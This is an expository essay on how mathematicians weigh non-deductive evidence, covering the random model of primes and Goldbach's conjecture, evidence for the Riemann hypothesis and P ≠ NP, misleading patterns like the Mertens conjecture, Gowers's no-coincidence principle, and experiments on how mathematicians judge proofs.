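Baker pointed out that mathematicians also have tables showing how many ways each even number can be written as a sum of two primes, and the count tends to grow. For 10 there are two ways (3 + 7 and 5 + 5), for 100 there are six, for 1,000 there are 28 and for 10 million there are 38,807. Small numbers are unrepresentative, but in a reassuring way, because they are the most likely to have no such sum.

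Gowers thinks Baker left out the best evidence, which is that mathematicians can predict these counts. They use the random model of the primes, the working assumption that, after allowing for small divisors, primes behave like numbers picked at random with the right density. For 10 million, the density alone gives a first estimate. A number m is prime with probability about 1/ln m, so m and 10,000,000 − m are both prime with probability about 1/(ln m × ln(10,000,000 − m)). Adding these probabilities over all five million pairs gives about 22,000.

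Small divisors change the estimate of 22,000. Because 10 million is even, the numbers in a pair are both odd half the time, whereas two unrelated numbers would both be odd only a quarter of the time. This doubles the estimate. Dividing 10 million by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so a pair avoids multiples of 3 only when both numbers leave a remainder of 2. That happens in 1/3 of pairs, compared with 4/9 for unrelated numbers, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Since 5 divides 10 million, it divides both numbers in a pair or neither, which multiplies the estimate by 5/4. All the larger primes together multiply it by about 0.94. The result is 22,000 × 2 × 3/4 × 5/4 × 0.94, or about 38,800. The true count is 38,807.

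This close agreement is an example of Pólya's surprising consequence, since there would be no reason to expect it if the random model were badly wrong. The tables contain a great many such agreements. The model also passes tests unrelated to Goldbach's conjecture. For example, it predicts about 3,425,300 pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19) below one billion, and the actual number is 3,424,506. Much less has been proved. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reports that nobody had yet proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, and that the best result, from an OpenAI model, was that some gap of at most 186 between primes occurs infinitely often.

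The random model more or less implies Goldbach's conjecture, so it cannot be more likely than the conjecture, which makes it puzzling that the model can support it. But as Gowers points out, the model can be more likely than the conjecture seemed before anyone noticed the connection. Someone who gave the conjecture a probability of 0.8 on its own, and gives the model 0.99 after seeing how many tests it has passed, should raise the conjecture's probability to about 0.99 or more.

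### How many exceptions to expect

The random model also gives an estimate of how many exceptions lie beyond the checked range. Just above 4 × 10^18, the even numbers with the fewest expected representations are those with no small odd prime factors, and each should have about 1.5 × 10^15. When there are many nearly independent chances of success and the expected number of successes is λ, the probability of no success is about e^(−λ). The probability that one of these numbers has no representation is therefore about e^(−1.5 × 10^15), a decimal that begins with more than 650 trillion zeros.

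There are infinitely many larger even numbers, but their chances of failing shrink fast enough that the total stays tiny. Apart from the effect of small divisors, the expected number of representations rises by about 0.0007 from one even number to the next, so the sum of all the probabilities is about 1,400 times the first one. Including all the larger numbers therefore removes three of the 650 trillion zeros in the first probability.

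The same calculation supports Baker's low opinion of the checks. In the random model, checking the even numbers up to 10,000 already leaves fewer than 10^−40 expected exceptions. The remaining checks, nearly all of the four quintillion, hardly changed this. They were useful mainly because they might have exposed a fault in the model.

Nobody should be as confident of Goldbach's conjecture as 650 trillion zeros would suggest, because the model could be wrong. The primes are the numbers left after striking out the multiples of 2, then of 3, and so on, and this orderly procedure could conceivably leave a hidden pattern. For a huge even number n to be an exception, n − p would have to be composite for every odd prime p below n − 1. Gowers calls this a conspiracy among the primes, and there is no sign of one among smaller numbers. Mathematicians also understand the apparent randomness of the primes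 well enough to have proved that every odd number from 9 upwards is a sum of three odd primes.

### The case for the Riemann hypothesis

Until its proof in November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had more varied evidence behind it, and experts disagreed more about how strong that evidence was. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is a complex number with real part above 1, and which Riemann extended to other values of s. The function is zero at the negative even numbers. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is 1/2. Equivalently, the number of primes up to x never differs from the integral of 1/ln t between 2 and x by much more than √x. Errors of about √x are also typical of x coin tosses, so the random model of the primes supports the hypothesis.

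Franklin tabulates the zeros found on the critical line, including Gram's 15 in 1903, Lehmer's 25,000 in 1956 and Gourdon's ten trillion in 2004. In 2020 Platt and Trudgian rigorously checked every zero with imaginary part up to 3 trillion, about 12 trillion zeros. Mathematicians had reason to expect a counterexample near an unusually high peak of the zeta function, and the highest peaks are rare and far up the line. Andrew Odlyzko, a leading expert on these computations, had therefore computed 175 million consecutive zeros near the 10^20th, and all of them were on the line.

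Mathematicians had also proved that at least 40% of the zeros lie on the line. Gowers reports an argument from his colleague Aled Walker that this is strong evidence that all of them do, even though it sounds weak. The zeros of such a natural function might all lie on the line, or they might scatter around it at random. It is much harder to imagine why a large share would lie exactly on the line and the rest elsewhere.

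Some of the best evidence for the Riemann hypothesis came from proofs of similar claims. André Weil proved its counterpart for certain other zeta functions, and mathematicians in the 1970s proved it for a wider class. Franklin notes that not all experts found the analogy close, and Gowers mentions more distant counterparts that are false. The analogy was close enough to help with the proof. Alpöge's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov had used for Weil's kind of zeta function.

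The zeros also seemed to be spaced like the eigenvalues of large random matrices (eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). This resemblance led to precise and otherwise unexpected predictions about the zeros, and computations agreed with them. Peter Sarnak, who believed strongly in the Riemann hypothesis, pointed out that mathematicians later proved many of its consequences without using it. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, is an early example, though Franklin counts it as only moderate support because the hypothesis implies so much more.

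Odlyzko was nevertheless agnostic. He concluded from his own data that the zeta function approaches its long-run behaviour so slowly that even the zeros near the 10^20th do not represent what happens much higher up. The typical size of the irregularities in the zeros depends on ln ln t, where t is the height. The value of ln ln t is about 3.4 at a height of 3 trillion and 3.8 near the 10^20th zero, and it reaches 10 only at heights with more than 9,500 digits. Odlyzko therefore thought that P(B | not A) was high, since the computed zeros might well all have been on the line even if the hypothesis was false. His objection also weakens the evidence from random matrices, which relied on the same computations, but it doesn't affect the evidence from Weil's theorems.

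### Aaronson's invisible fence

Nobody can test P ≠ NP by working through cases in order, as people did with Goldbach's conjecture. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (2014), Aaronson argued that it had nonetheless passed severe tests, and that its probability was more like 99% than 50%. His argument relies on the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Researchers have shown that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete and have found fast methods for tens of thousands of others. They have never found a problem that belongs to both groups, although a single one would prove that P equals NP.

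The lists come extremely close to each other. In 3-SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so as to satisfy a list of clauses such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Each such clause fails for only one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so random settings satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, and a known fast method always does about this well. Gowers describes a result by Johan Håstad that if a fast method could reliably beat 7/8, even slightly, then P would equal NP.

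Aaronson's example is Set Cover, where the goal is to cover n items with as few sets as possible from a given collection. A simple method that Chvátal analysed in 1979 never needs more than about ln n times the smallest possible number of sets. Improving this guarantee by even 1% would imply that P equals NP. The proofs that simple methods work are unrelated to the proofs that better methods would imply P equals NP, yet both give the same limit, which is exactly ln n for Set Cover and exactly 7/8 for another problem. Aaronson wrote that it was as if an invisible electric fence kept the easy and hard problems apart.

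The exact points where algorithms and impossibility proofs meet are better evidence that P ≠ NP than the fact that no algorithm has gone past them. An algorithm that did would give a fast method for an NP-complete problem, and we already knew that nobody had found one, so its absence adds little. If P ≠ NP, each problem has a true limit, and we would expect algorithms and impossibility proofs to approach it from opposite sides. If P = NP, those limits don't exist and the meeting points need another explanation. They may mark the limits of the methods people have thought of so far.

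Dick Lipton and Ken Regan raised a related doubt in *could we have felt evidence for sdp p* (2014). Fast methods for semidefinite programming, a broad class of optimisation problems, grew out of Leonid Khachiyan's work on a simpler class. Lipton and Regan asked whether, before that work, an argument like Aaronson's might have seemed to show that no such methods existed.

Aaronson also argued from coincidences in running times, but this part of his argument has since failed. He and two colleagues had a method for solving a certain kind of game, and a way to turn any 3-SAT problem into a game of that kind. Combining the two solved 3-SAT in a time that grew exponentially with the number of variables, no better than trying every setting. If either half had been a little more efficient, the combination would have beaten exponential time. Aaronson knew of many such near misses and took them as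 a strong sign that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that need less, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes. These algorithms are still too slow to show that P = NP, and they don't affect the meeting points at 7/8 and ln n. But the near misses in running time turned out to be misleading, which is a reason to trust the rest of his argument somewhat less.

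According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs on 23 November of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The standard example concerns the determinant and the permanent, two expressions formed from a square grid of numbers. They look almost the same, but there are fast methods only for the determinant. By Pólya's reasoning, the proofs make P ≠ NP more credible to the extent that the two claims have a common cause. Aaronson wrote in response that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

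### When checked cases mislead

Some claims have failed after passing an enormous number of checks. The integral of 1/ln t slightly overestimates the number of primes in every table anyone has compiled. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the integral gives about 78,627. Franklin recounts that people believed for many years that this always happened, until Littlewood proved otherwise. His proof did not identify a number where the integral underestimates the count, but in 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the first such number comes before about 10^(10^(10^34)), which became known as the Skewes number. Later calculations found that there is probably one near 1.4 × 10^316, still far beyond any table.

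The integral tends to overestimate the number of primes by roughly √x / ln x because it better matches a count that includes each square of a prime as half a prime. The primes also fluctuate around their average density, in waves that correspond to the zeros of the zeta function. These waves are usually too small to cancel the excess, but very occasionally enough of them line up to do so.

The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to x. The total skips any number divisible by a square larger than 1, adds 1 for each remaining number with an even number of prime factors, and subtracts 1 for each with an odd number. For x = 10 the total is −1. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that the total always stays between −√x and √x once x is above 1. Computers have confirmed this up to 10^16, and between x = 200 and that point the total never gets more than 60% of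 the way to either limit. But in 1985 Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false, without finding an x for which it fails.

Gowers's favourite example is e^(π√163), which is not a whole number. Its decimal expansion begins 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925, so anyone who stopped after twelve decimal places would reasonably conclude that it is one. The expression equals 640,320³ + 744 plus a series of corrections, the largest of which is about −196,884/640,320³, or −0.00000000000075. This formula explains both why the number is so close to a whole number and why it isn't one.

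Mathematicians have computed trillions of digits of π and believe that it is normal, meaning its digits show no bias. Gowers explains why the near-integer e^(π√163) should not shake this belief. Its pattern lasted for a long time and then stopped, whereas for π to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to start after 62.8 trillion digits without one, and it is very hard to imagine why one would.

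With both the prime counts and the Mertens total, people saw a departure from randomness and expected it to last forever. If coin tosses decided the pluses and minuses, the Mertens total would go outside its limits about a fifth of the time, so staying within them up to 10^16 was a striking pattern. Similarly, random errors in the prime estimate would fall on both sides, but the observed errors all fell on one. An exception to Goldbach's conjecture would instead be a huge departure from randomness that began only after four quintillion. The Riemann hypothesis was a harder case because, although its failure would also have been a late departure, the slow behaviour of the zeta function was a conceivable reason for one.

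A purely statistical test cannot make this distinction. Franklin cites an analysis by Gronau and Wagenmakers, who compared the hypothesis that all ten digits are equally common in π with the alternative that they are not. They found that the first 100 million digits are 1.86 × 10^30 times more probable if the digits are equally common. But a bias that starts at the hundred-trillionth digit would not change those 100 million digits, so they are no evidence against it. The case against a late bias depends on the belief that such a bias would need a reason.

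### Coincidences and miracles

Gowers states this belief as the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. He adds that the reason tends to be easier to find when the coincidence is greater. For instance, if π had only finitely many 7s in its decimal expansion, he would expect that somebody could discover why.

The word "outrageous" matters, because small coincidences happen without any reason. Six 9s in a row appear among the first 800 digits of π. In a random sequence of that length, the chance of a run of six equal digits is a little under 1%. Gowers finds the run surprising, but not surprising enough to need an explanation. Mathematicians have no agreed threshold for when a coincidence does need one.

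P = NP would not obviously be a coincidence, so Gowers widens the principle to cover what he calls miracles. If P = NP, computers' ability to multiply quickly would guarantee that they can factor quickly. This would be astonishing, although it is unclear what its probability would mean. According to the no-miracle principle, an apparent miracle in mathematics also has a reason, and Gowers doubts that P = NP has one.

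The principle helps explain why people can be so sure of a claim they are far from proving. Gowers credits Don Zagier with observing that many problems in number theory are hard because they ask for a proof that exactly what one would expect does happen. There would have to be an explanation if Goldbach's conjecture were false, but if it is true, there may be nothing in particular to explain, and so no obvious place for a proof to start.

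Gowers bases both principles on long experience rather than deriving them from anything more basic, and he says he finds them rather mysterious. That experience may be selective, since mathematicians remember the coincidences they managed to explain and may never notice the others.

### Natural statements and Goodman's riddle

These principles work only for claims that are natural in some sense. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why with an invented word, "grue", which in Gowers's version means green until the start of 2050 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but nobody expects emeralds to turn blue in 2050. The evidence seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green but not the claim that they are all grue, and it is surprisingly hard to explain why.

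Gowers constructs a mathematical version from Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(k, k) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either k people who all know each other or k who are all strangers. R(3, 3), for example, is 6. When Gowers wrote in 2023, he gave the best general bounds as roughly (√2)^k and 4^k. He and, he thinks, almost all specialists were confident that R(k, k) grows like C^k for some constant C between √2 and 4. Now consider the formula

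D(k) = (2 + cos(π log₂ k)/10)^k

D(k) equals 2.1^k when k is an even power of 2 (4, 16, 64 and so on) and 1.9^k when k is an odd power of 2 (2, 8, 32 and so on). Suppose somebody showed that R(k, k) is close to 2.1^k for one enormous even power of 2. This result would fit D(k) and 2.1^k equally well, but specialists would take it as evidence for 2.1^k and ignore D(k).

For some claims of this type, the no-miracle principle is enough. Gowers proposes a variant of Goldbach's conjecture in which powers of 2^1,000,000,000 are never sums of two primes but all other even numbers above 2 are. Every check so far agrees with it. But the variant would be false without any miracle if the primes just went on behaving as they do now. Goldbach's conjecture could fail only through a miracle, so the lack of any sign of one counts in its favour.

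For D(k), Gowers relies on an account of naturalness. He suggests that a statement is more natural the less it depends on fixed items unconnected with the problem. He illustrates this with a letter puzzle: if abc becomes abd, what should abbcccdddd become? Changing the last letter gives abbcccddde, but most people prefer abbccceeeee, which continues the pattern of one a, two b's and three c's by replacing the four d's with five e's. The 10 and the cosine in D(k) have no connection with parties or acquaintances. The 1/2 in the Riemann hypothesis is connected with its problem, because the critical line is the only vertical line that the main symmetry of the zeta function leaves in place.

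What counts as natural also depends on what one knows. When every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the inside of the circle into regions. There are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, so someone who knows only these numbers would naturally guess that the count keeps doubling. But a short argument shows that the count never exceeds n⁴, which repeated doubling eventually does. For someone who knows this, the natural guess is the simplest polynomial through the five values, which gives 31 for six points. Gowers puts his credence in some exact formula of this kind at about 3/4, and the chance of getting 31 without one at about 1/6. The count for six points is 31, which raises his credence to 18/19 by Bayes's theorem.

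Gowers roughly defines a miracle as an event that has a simple description and was very improbable beforehand, but he acknowledges that he has no definition of a miracle or of a nice formula that avoids Goodman's grue problem. The length of the shortest description is an obvious measure of simplicity, but it depends on the language. In a language with basic words for "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2050 and green afterwards), "green" would have to be defined as grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards. Counting a formula's arbitrary constants has the same weakness, because one can hide them inside a newly named function.

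One could instead call a notion natural if it has worked well in past predictions and explanations, which is close to Goodman's own answer. This avoids defining naturalness in terms of itself. But relying on it means assuming that notions that have worked before will keep working, and not just until 2050, which brings back the riddle. The best available definition seems to be one relative to a chosen language and a stated body of knowledge. It need not be circular, but somebody has to choose the language, and mathematicians choose theirs partly by their sense of what is natural.

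## What have experiments shown about how people judge mathematical claims?

When mathematicians explain why a conjecture is probably true, they usually mention several kinds of evidence together, so it is hard to tell how much each kind counts. Experimenters can separate them by showing different people versions of an argument that differ in one detail and comparing their answers.

### The author's name

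In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos varied whether readers knew who had written an argument. Their first experiment, conducted online, involved 190 research mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 undergraduates at three highly ranked British universities. Each participant read three arguments, randomly presented with or without the author's name, and rated each on a slider from 0% (not persuaded) to 100% (totally persuaded).

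The first argument, by Gowers, was for the unproved claim that π has a million 7s in a row somewhere in its decimal expansion. The digits of π look random, and a random sequence would eventually contain such a run. The second was a picture that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood had offered as the only proof needed for a theorem about repeatedly applying a continuous, increasing function. The third was a textbook's proof of an upper limit on the nth prime.

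A second experiment, with 71 mathematicians in the United States, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by Pólya. A third, with 214 mathematicians, used the original arguments again, with a more precise question about how far each one persuaded readers that its claim was true. The table gives the average ratings, first without the author's name and then with it.

| Argument | Students, experiment 1 | Researchers, experiment 1 | Researchers, experiment 2 | Researchers, experiment 3 |
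|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million 7s in π (Gowers) | 46 → 51 | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 41 → 34 | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Limit on the nth prime (textbook) | 74 → 75 | 82 → 80 | not used | 90 → 84 |
| Area under a curve (Pólya) | not used | not used | 79 → 79 | not used |

Researchers rated Gowers's argument 10 to 12 points higher, and Littlewood's picture 11 to 24 points higher, when they saw the author's name. The name made no statistically significant difference to their ratings of either ordinary proof. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that Gowers's name influenced students too, but the evidence for this is weaker. The students' ratings rose by 5 points, barely more than the standard error, and the conclusion depends on pooling the students with the researchers.

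Students did not rate Littlewood's picture higher when it carried his name. Of the 36 students who commented on it, 13 objected that a picture is not a proof, compared with 2 of the 35 researchers. Another 12 researchers, but no students, discussed how easily they could turn the picture into a proof. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that a name affects only readers who are still in doubt after reading the argument, and that many students had no doubt because their teachers had warned them against pictures. This explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the students' average rating of 41% without the name doesn't look like outright rejection. *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, also by Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, reports another pair of experiments, in which both students and researchers were more persuaded by a picture when text described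 it.

One researcher's reason for trusting Gowers's name was that a reputable mathematician would presumably tell readers if he knew of convincing evidence against the claim. This seems a good reason to give the name some weight, since few readers can know everything relevant to the digits of π. It is a weaker reason to trust the picture, because a researcher with some time to spare could probably have turned it into a proof, and then Littlewood's reputation would no longer have mattered.

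These ratings are not credences, since someone who already believes that π contains a million 7s in a row can truthfully answer 0% if the argument adds nothing to that belief. One mathematician gave Gowers's argument 2% because a journal should reject a paper that argued this way, while another gave it 80% because it would be surprising if the claim turned out false. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2008) identified at least five ways to understand such a question in *How persuaded are you?* The average of 24% in the third experiment therefore doesn't show that mathematicians thought the claim was probably false, and we can't grade it with the Brier score.

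An author's name may matter more when readers have to decide how much effort to put into a proof. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians judged six arguments, supposedly by other mathematicians or by undergraduates. Their judgements of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. In a study by Keith Weber, six of eight mathematicians said the author would influence how they read a proof. One said they would work hard to justify an odd step in a friend's proof but would be less inclined to do so in a student's.

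### Evidence from examples

*How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2014) describes an experiment in which Weber told 97 mathematicians about a sequence of whole numbers and asked how far the evidence persuaded them that none was a perfect square. One group saw that the first 12 terms were not squares and learned that a computer had found no squares among the first 10,000. The other group saw that the terms alternately left remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 4, and learned that this pattern continued for the first 10,000 terms. A square always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so the pattern also rules out squares wherever it holds.

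The average rating was 16% in the group that saw only the lack of squares and 44% in the group that saw the pattern. The mathematicians were right to find the pattern more persuasive. Squares are rare among large numbers (about one in 2,000 near a million and one in two million near a trillion), so a fast-growing sequence may well go many terms without one by chance. But if the remainders were random, they would have a (1/4)^10,000 chance of following the pattern for 10,000 terms. Pólya's rule about surprising consequences gives the same ranking.

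Individual mathematicians disagreed widely about how strong the evidence was, with ratings of the pattern ranging from 0% to 100%. Of the 49 people who saw it, 8 found it at least as persuasive as some proofs they read, while 11 said it had hardly raised their confidence. In their own work, 26 of the 97 said, a large number of examples had at some point convinced them that a claim was true.

Teachers often warn students against relying on examples by citing the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a perfect square when n is a positive whole number. The claim first fails at about n = 3 × 10^25, which is far too large to reach by trying values in order. Weber and colleagues think this is a poor reason to distrust examples in general, because the claim is only that some numbers lack a rare property.

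A rough estimate gives reason to doubt the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a square for any positive integer n. Near 1141n², about one number in 68n is a square. If we treat 1141n² + 1 as a random number of that size, the expected number of exceptions up to n = N is the sum of 1/(68n), or roughly (ln N)/68. This is only about 0.4 for the first trillion values of n, so finding no exceptions among them is unsurprising. But the sum grows without limit, and at the first actual exception it is about 0.9. Someone who made this estimate would expect the claim to fail eventually, however many checks it had passed.

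### Disagreements about proofs

Mathematicians also disagree about whether some arguments are proofs. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research mathematicians a short argument for the standard calculus formula that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The argument swapped the order of taking a limit and integrating, which can give wrong results. The swap is legitimate in this case, but the argument didn't explain why.

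Of the 109 mathematicians, 80 judged the argument invalid and 29 judged it valid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with only 17% of the pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident. When the researchers pointed out the unexplained swap, most of the 29 agreed the criticism was reasonable, but 24 of them said it was not enough to make the argument invalid.

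The mathematicians in this study had no need to doubt the formula, which is in calculus textbooks. They disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, so their answers are weak evidence of how well they judge whether claims are true. Mathematicians also disagree less about some other proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but regarded these as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently.

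### Eight factorial in five seconds

In an experiment published in 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Students who saw it written as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320.

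Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then don't raise the result enough to allow for the rest. The product of the first four numbers is 24 in the rising order and 1,680 in the falling order, so the falling order should lead to higher estimates. Both groups were short of time, so errors are understandable, but a good estimator should still be too high about as often as too low, and these students were mostly far too low.

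Bye, Marupudi and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration information reduces bias during estimation of factorials*, repeated the experiment with 140 people. Most again guessed too low, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Each person then estimated the product in the opposite order, and comparing each person's two answers revealed the order effect. This is a clearer sign of incoherence than the 1973 result, in which each student estimated only one product, because here the same people gave different answers to two questions they could have recognised as the same.

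A reference value helps people estimate, but they don't automatically work out what follows from it. Bye and colleagues told some people that 10! is 3,628,800 and others that 6! is 720, then asked everyone to estimate 8! again. The median estimate was 38,000 in the first group but only 2,678.5 in the second. People in the second group could have found the exact answer, 40,320, by multiplying 720 by 7 and then by 8. Multiplying by 7 alone gives 5,040, which is already higher than at least half of their estimates.

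Bye and colleagues call these reference values "calibration information", but their experiment didn't test calibration in the sense of how well credences match outcomes. Each participant gave one estimate and didn't say how sure they were. The experiment could have tested calibration by asking participants many questions such as how likely 8! was to exceed 10,000, then comparing their credences with the correct answers.

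### Why long proofs can be convincing

If each step of a proof has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a proof with more than about 700 steps probably contains an error. Yet mathematicians are often nearly certain of theorems with much longer proofs. This puzzle goes back to David Hume, and *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) offers a model of how such certainty could arise.

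They treat a proof as a network in which each claim has links to the claims it relies on and the claims that rely on it. A simulated reader starts by marking most of the claims true, say 75% of them at random, and then reconsiders them one at a time. For each claim, let D be the number of linked claims with the same mark minus the number with the opposite mark. If D is negative, the reader changes the mark. Otherwise the reader changes it with probability

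P = e^(−2βD) / (1 + e^(−2βD))

where β is the strength of the links. A link's strength depends on ε, the chance of error in a single step, through the formula ε = 1/(1 + e^(2β)). Suppose that ε is 1%. If a claim has four links, two to claims marked true and two to claims marked false, then D = 0 and the reader changes its mark half the time. If D = 1, the reader changes it 1% of the time, and if D = 2, only about 0.01% of the time. After the reader has considered each claim about ten times, the degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that it spent marked true.

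Readers therefore become more confident of a step when they believe either the claims it follows from or the claims that follow from it. Viteri and DeDeo use the term "abduction" for reasoning from a consequence back to the step that supports it. Many mathematicians say they do something similar. Of 54 who had refereed papers, 74% told Mejia-Ramos and Weber that they often work through a proof's steps on a specific example, and that this increases their confidence in the proof.

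The network also matters because it can contain several routes between two claims. An earlier version of the paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (2020), compares one chain of 2k steps with two independent chains of k steps. If each step has an error probability of ε, the single chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^(2k), while the two shorter chains both fail with probability (1 − (1 − ε)^k)². With k = 100 and ε = 0.001, the probabilities are 18% and 0.9%. Longer routes are more likely to fail, but the number of routes can grow fast enough to make up for it.

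To see whether real proofs have enough routes, Viteri and DeDeo took 48 proofs that mathematicians had built in Coq, a proof-checking program. They added five networks from human texts: Euclid's *Elements*, Apollonius's *Conics*, an algebra textbook, a recent paper in group theory and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The human texts leave out many small steps, so Euclid's own text gave a network of 475 claims, while the Coq version gave 174,597. In both kinds of network, most claims rely on only a few others, but a small number support hundreds. The share of claims that support d others falls roughly as 1/d², slowly enough to leave many of these heavily used claims, which create extra routes.

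When ε is close to 50%, the links carry almost no information and the simulated reader stays unsure. As ε falls to around 10%, belief rises suddenly towards certainty across the whole network. Viteri and DeDeo call this an epistemic phase transition because their equations come from a model of magnets, in which atoms suddenly line up with their neighbours below a critical temperature. At ε = 1%, the reader was more than 99% sure of the final theorem in 36 of the 48 Coq proofs. For Euclid's text the figure was above 99.9%, whereas a single chain of 475 steps with the same error rate would be free of errors less than 1% of the time. The reader was only 94% sure of Wiles's theorem, partly because he didn't mention every basic result each time he used it, so the network had fewer links.

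More confidence in one direction of reasoning doesn't always increase a reader's final belief. For the four colour theorem, with a 10% error rate in deduction, the reader's final belief rises as abduction becomes more reliable, but falls again once the error rate of abduction drops below about 1%. At that point, a passing doubt about the conclusion lowers belief in every step, and the evidence for the steps is too weak to restore it. A mathematician in this position would reject a sound proof because its conclusion seemed too strange.

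The model explains how readers could become certain of a theorem, but not whether their certainty is justified. The update rule treats true and false alike, so a reader who began by doubting most of the claims would become nearly certain that the theorem was false. An invalid proof with enough links might also seem convincing. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that testing whether failed proofs have different networks would require a collection of such proofs. The study used real proofs but simulated the reader, so the results don't show that people form beliefs this way.

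### Can people reason with degrees of belief?

Keeping many beliefs consistent can be hard, whether they are plain beliefs or degrees of belief. To have fully coherent credences about 475 claims, a person might need a probability for every combination of true and false, and there are about 10^143 combinations. Checking that 475 plain beliefs are consistent could mean going through just as many. Nobody concludes from this that people can't reason with plain beliefs, so it isn't a good reason to conclude that they can't reason with degrees of belief. People can take shortcuts in both cases. For example, Viteri and DeDeo's simulated reader looks only at the claims directly linked to the one under consideration.

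Another possible objection is that people have only plain beliefs about likelihood, such as "this is strong evidence", rather than degrees of belief. Weber's experiment can't distinguish the two, since a mathematician could express either as a position on a slider. It does show that, on average, mathematicians responded more strongly to the better evidence. This matters more for judging whether they reason well than the form of their beliefs does.

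### Why two proofs are better than one

In *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, Wolpert and Kinney (2020) apply the idea of random error to mathematicians as a community. They model the community as a computer that makes some random choices and keeps a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims. A claim pairs a question with an answer, for instance that a statement is a theorem, that its negation is a theorem or that it is undecidable. In each round the computer adds questions, tries to answer them, moves any answered questions to the list of claims and occasionally withdraws an old claim. Because of the random choices, two runs can reach different conclusions.

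Now imagine a great many runs, each lasting indefinitely. Wolpert and Kinney define the probability of answer v to question q as

P(v | q) = P(q, v) / P(q)

where P(q, v) is the probability that a run accepts answer v to question q, and P(q) is the probability that it accepts any answer to q. They also define a version that counts only the runs that accept some given set of other claims, so the probability can change as the community learns more.

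This probability concerns what mathematicians would eventually accept, which could be false. If nearly every run contained the same mistake, the wrong answer would have a high probability. Wolpert and Kinney also ask whether mathematics itself might be random, but one can use their model of fallible mathematicians without accepting that it is.

They argue that the model justifies greater confidence in a claim when several lines of reasoning support it. Bayes's theorem shows why in a made-up case. Suppose a claim starts with a credence of 50%, and an attempt to prove it produces a convincing proof half the time if the claim is true and a convincing but flawed proof 5% of the time if it is false. One convincing proof then raises the credence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. A second raises it to 99% and a third to 99.9%, provided the proofs' errors are independent.

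Errors in different proofs are often not independent, because the proofs may rely on the same lemma or on an assumption that nobody has questioned. Suppose that when a claim is false and already has one convincing but flawed proof, a second attempt has a 40% chance of producing another. The second proof then raises the credence in the claim only from 91% to 93%. A mathematician should therefore check how much the proofs have in common before counting them.

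### When to rely on other people

In another survey by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 72% of 118 research mathematicians agreed that they often believe a proof is correct because an academic journal has published it. Such trust is reasonable for someone who lacks the time or training to check the proof. Weber and colleagues give the example of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra whose complete proof would run to more than 10,000 pages. A student who can't yet follow the proof that π is irrational also has good reason to believe a teacher who says it is.

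Referees are in a different position, because readers rely on them to check proofs. In Weber's study, eight mathematicians read short arguments and were unsure of a step on 77 occasions. They wrote out a proof on 15 of these occasions, sketched an informal argument on 33 and tried examples on 19, often only one or a few. Among 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 43% said they often accept a doubtful step after checking one or more carefully chosen examples, and 28% disagreed. A few examples can quickly expose a step that usually fails, but they will probably miss one that rarely fails.

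Some referees also rely on the author's reputation. Of the same 54 mathematicians, 39% agreed that they are often very confident in a submitted proof because they trust its author, while 41% disagreed. If a referee approved a proof because of its author, a reader who trusts the published proof because of both its author and its journal is counting the author's reputation twice.

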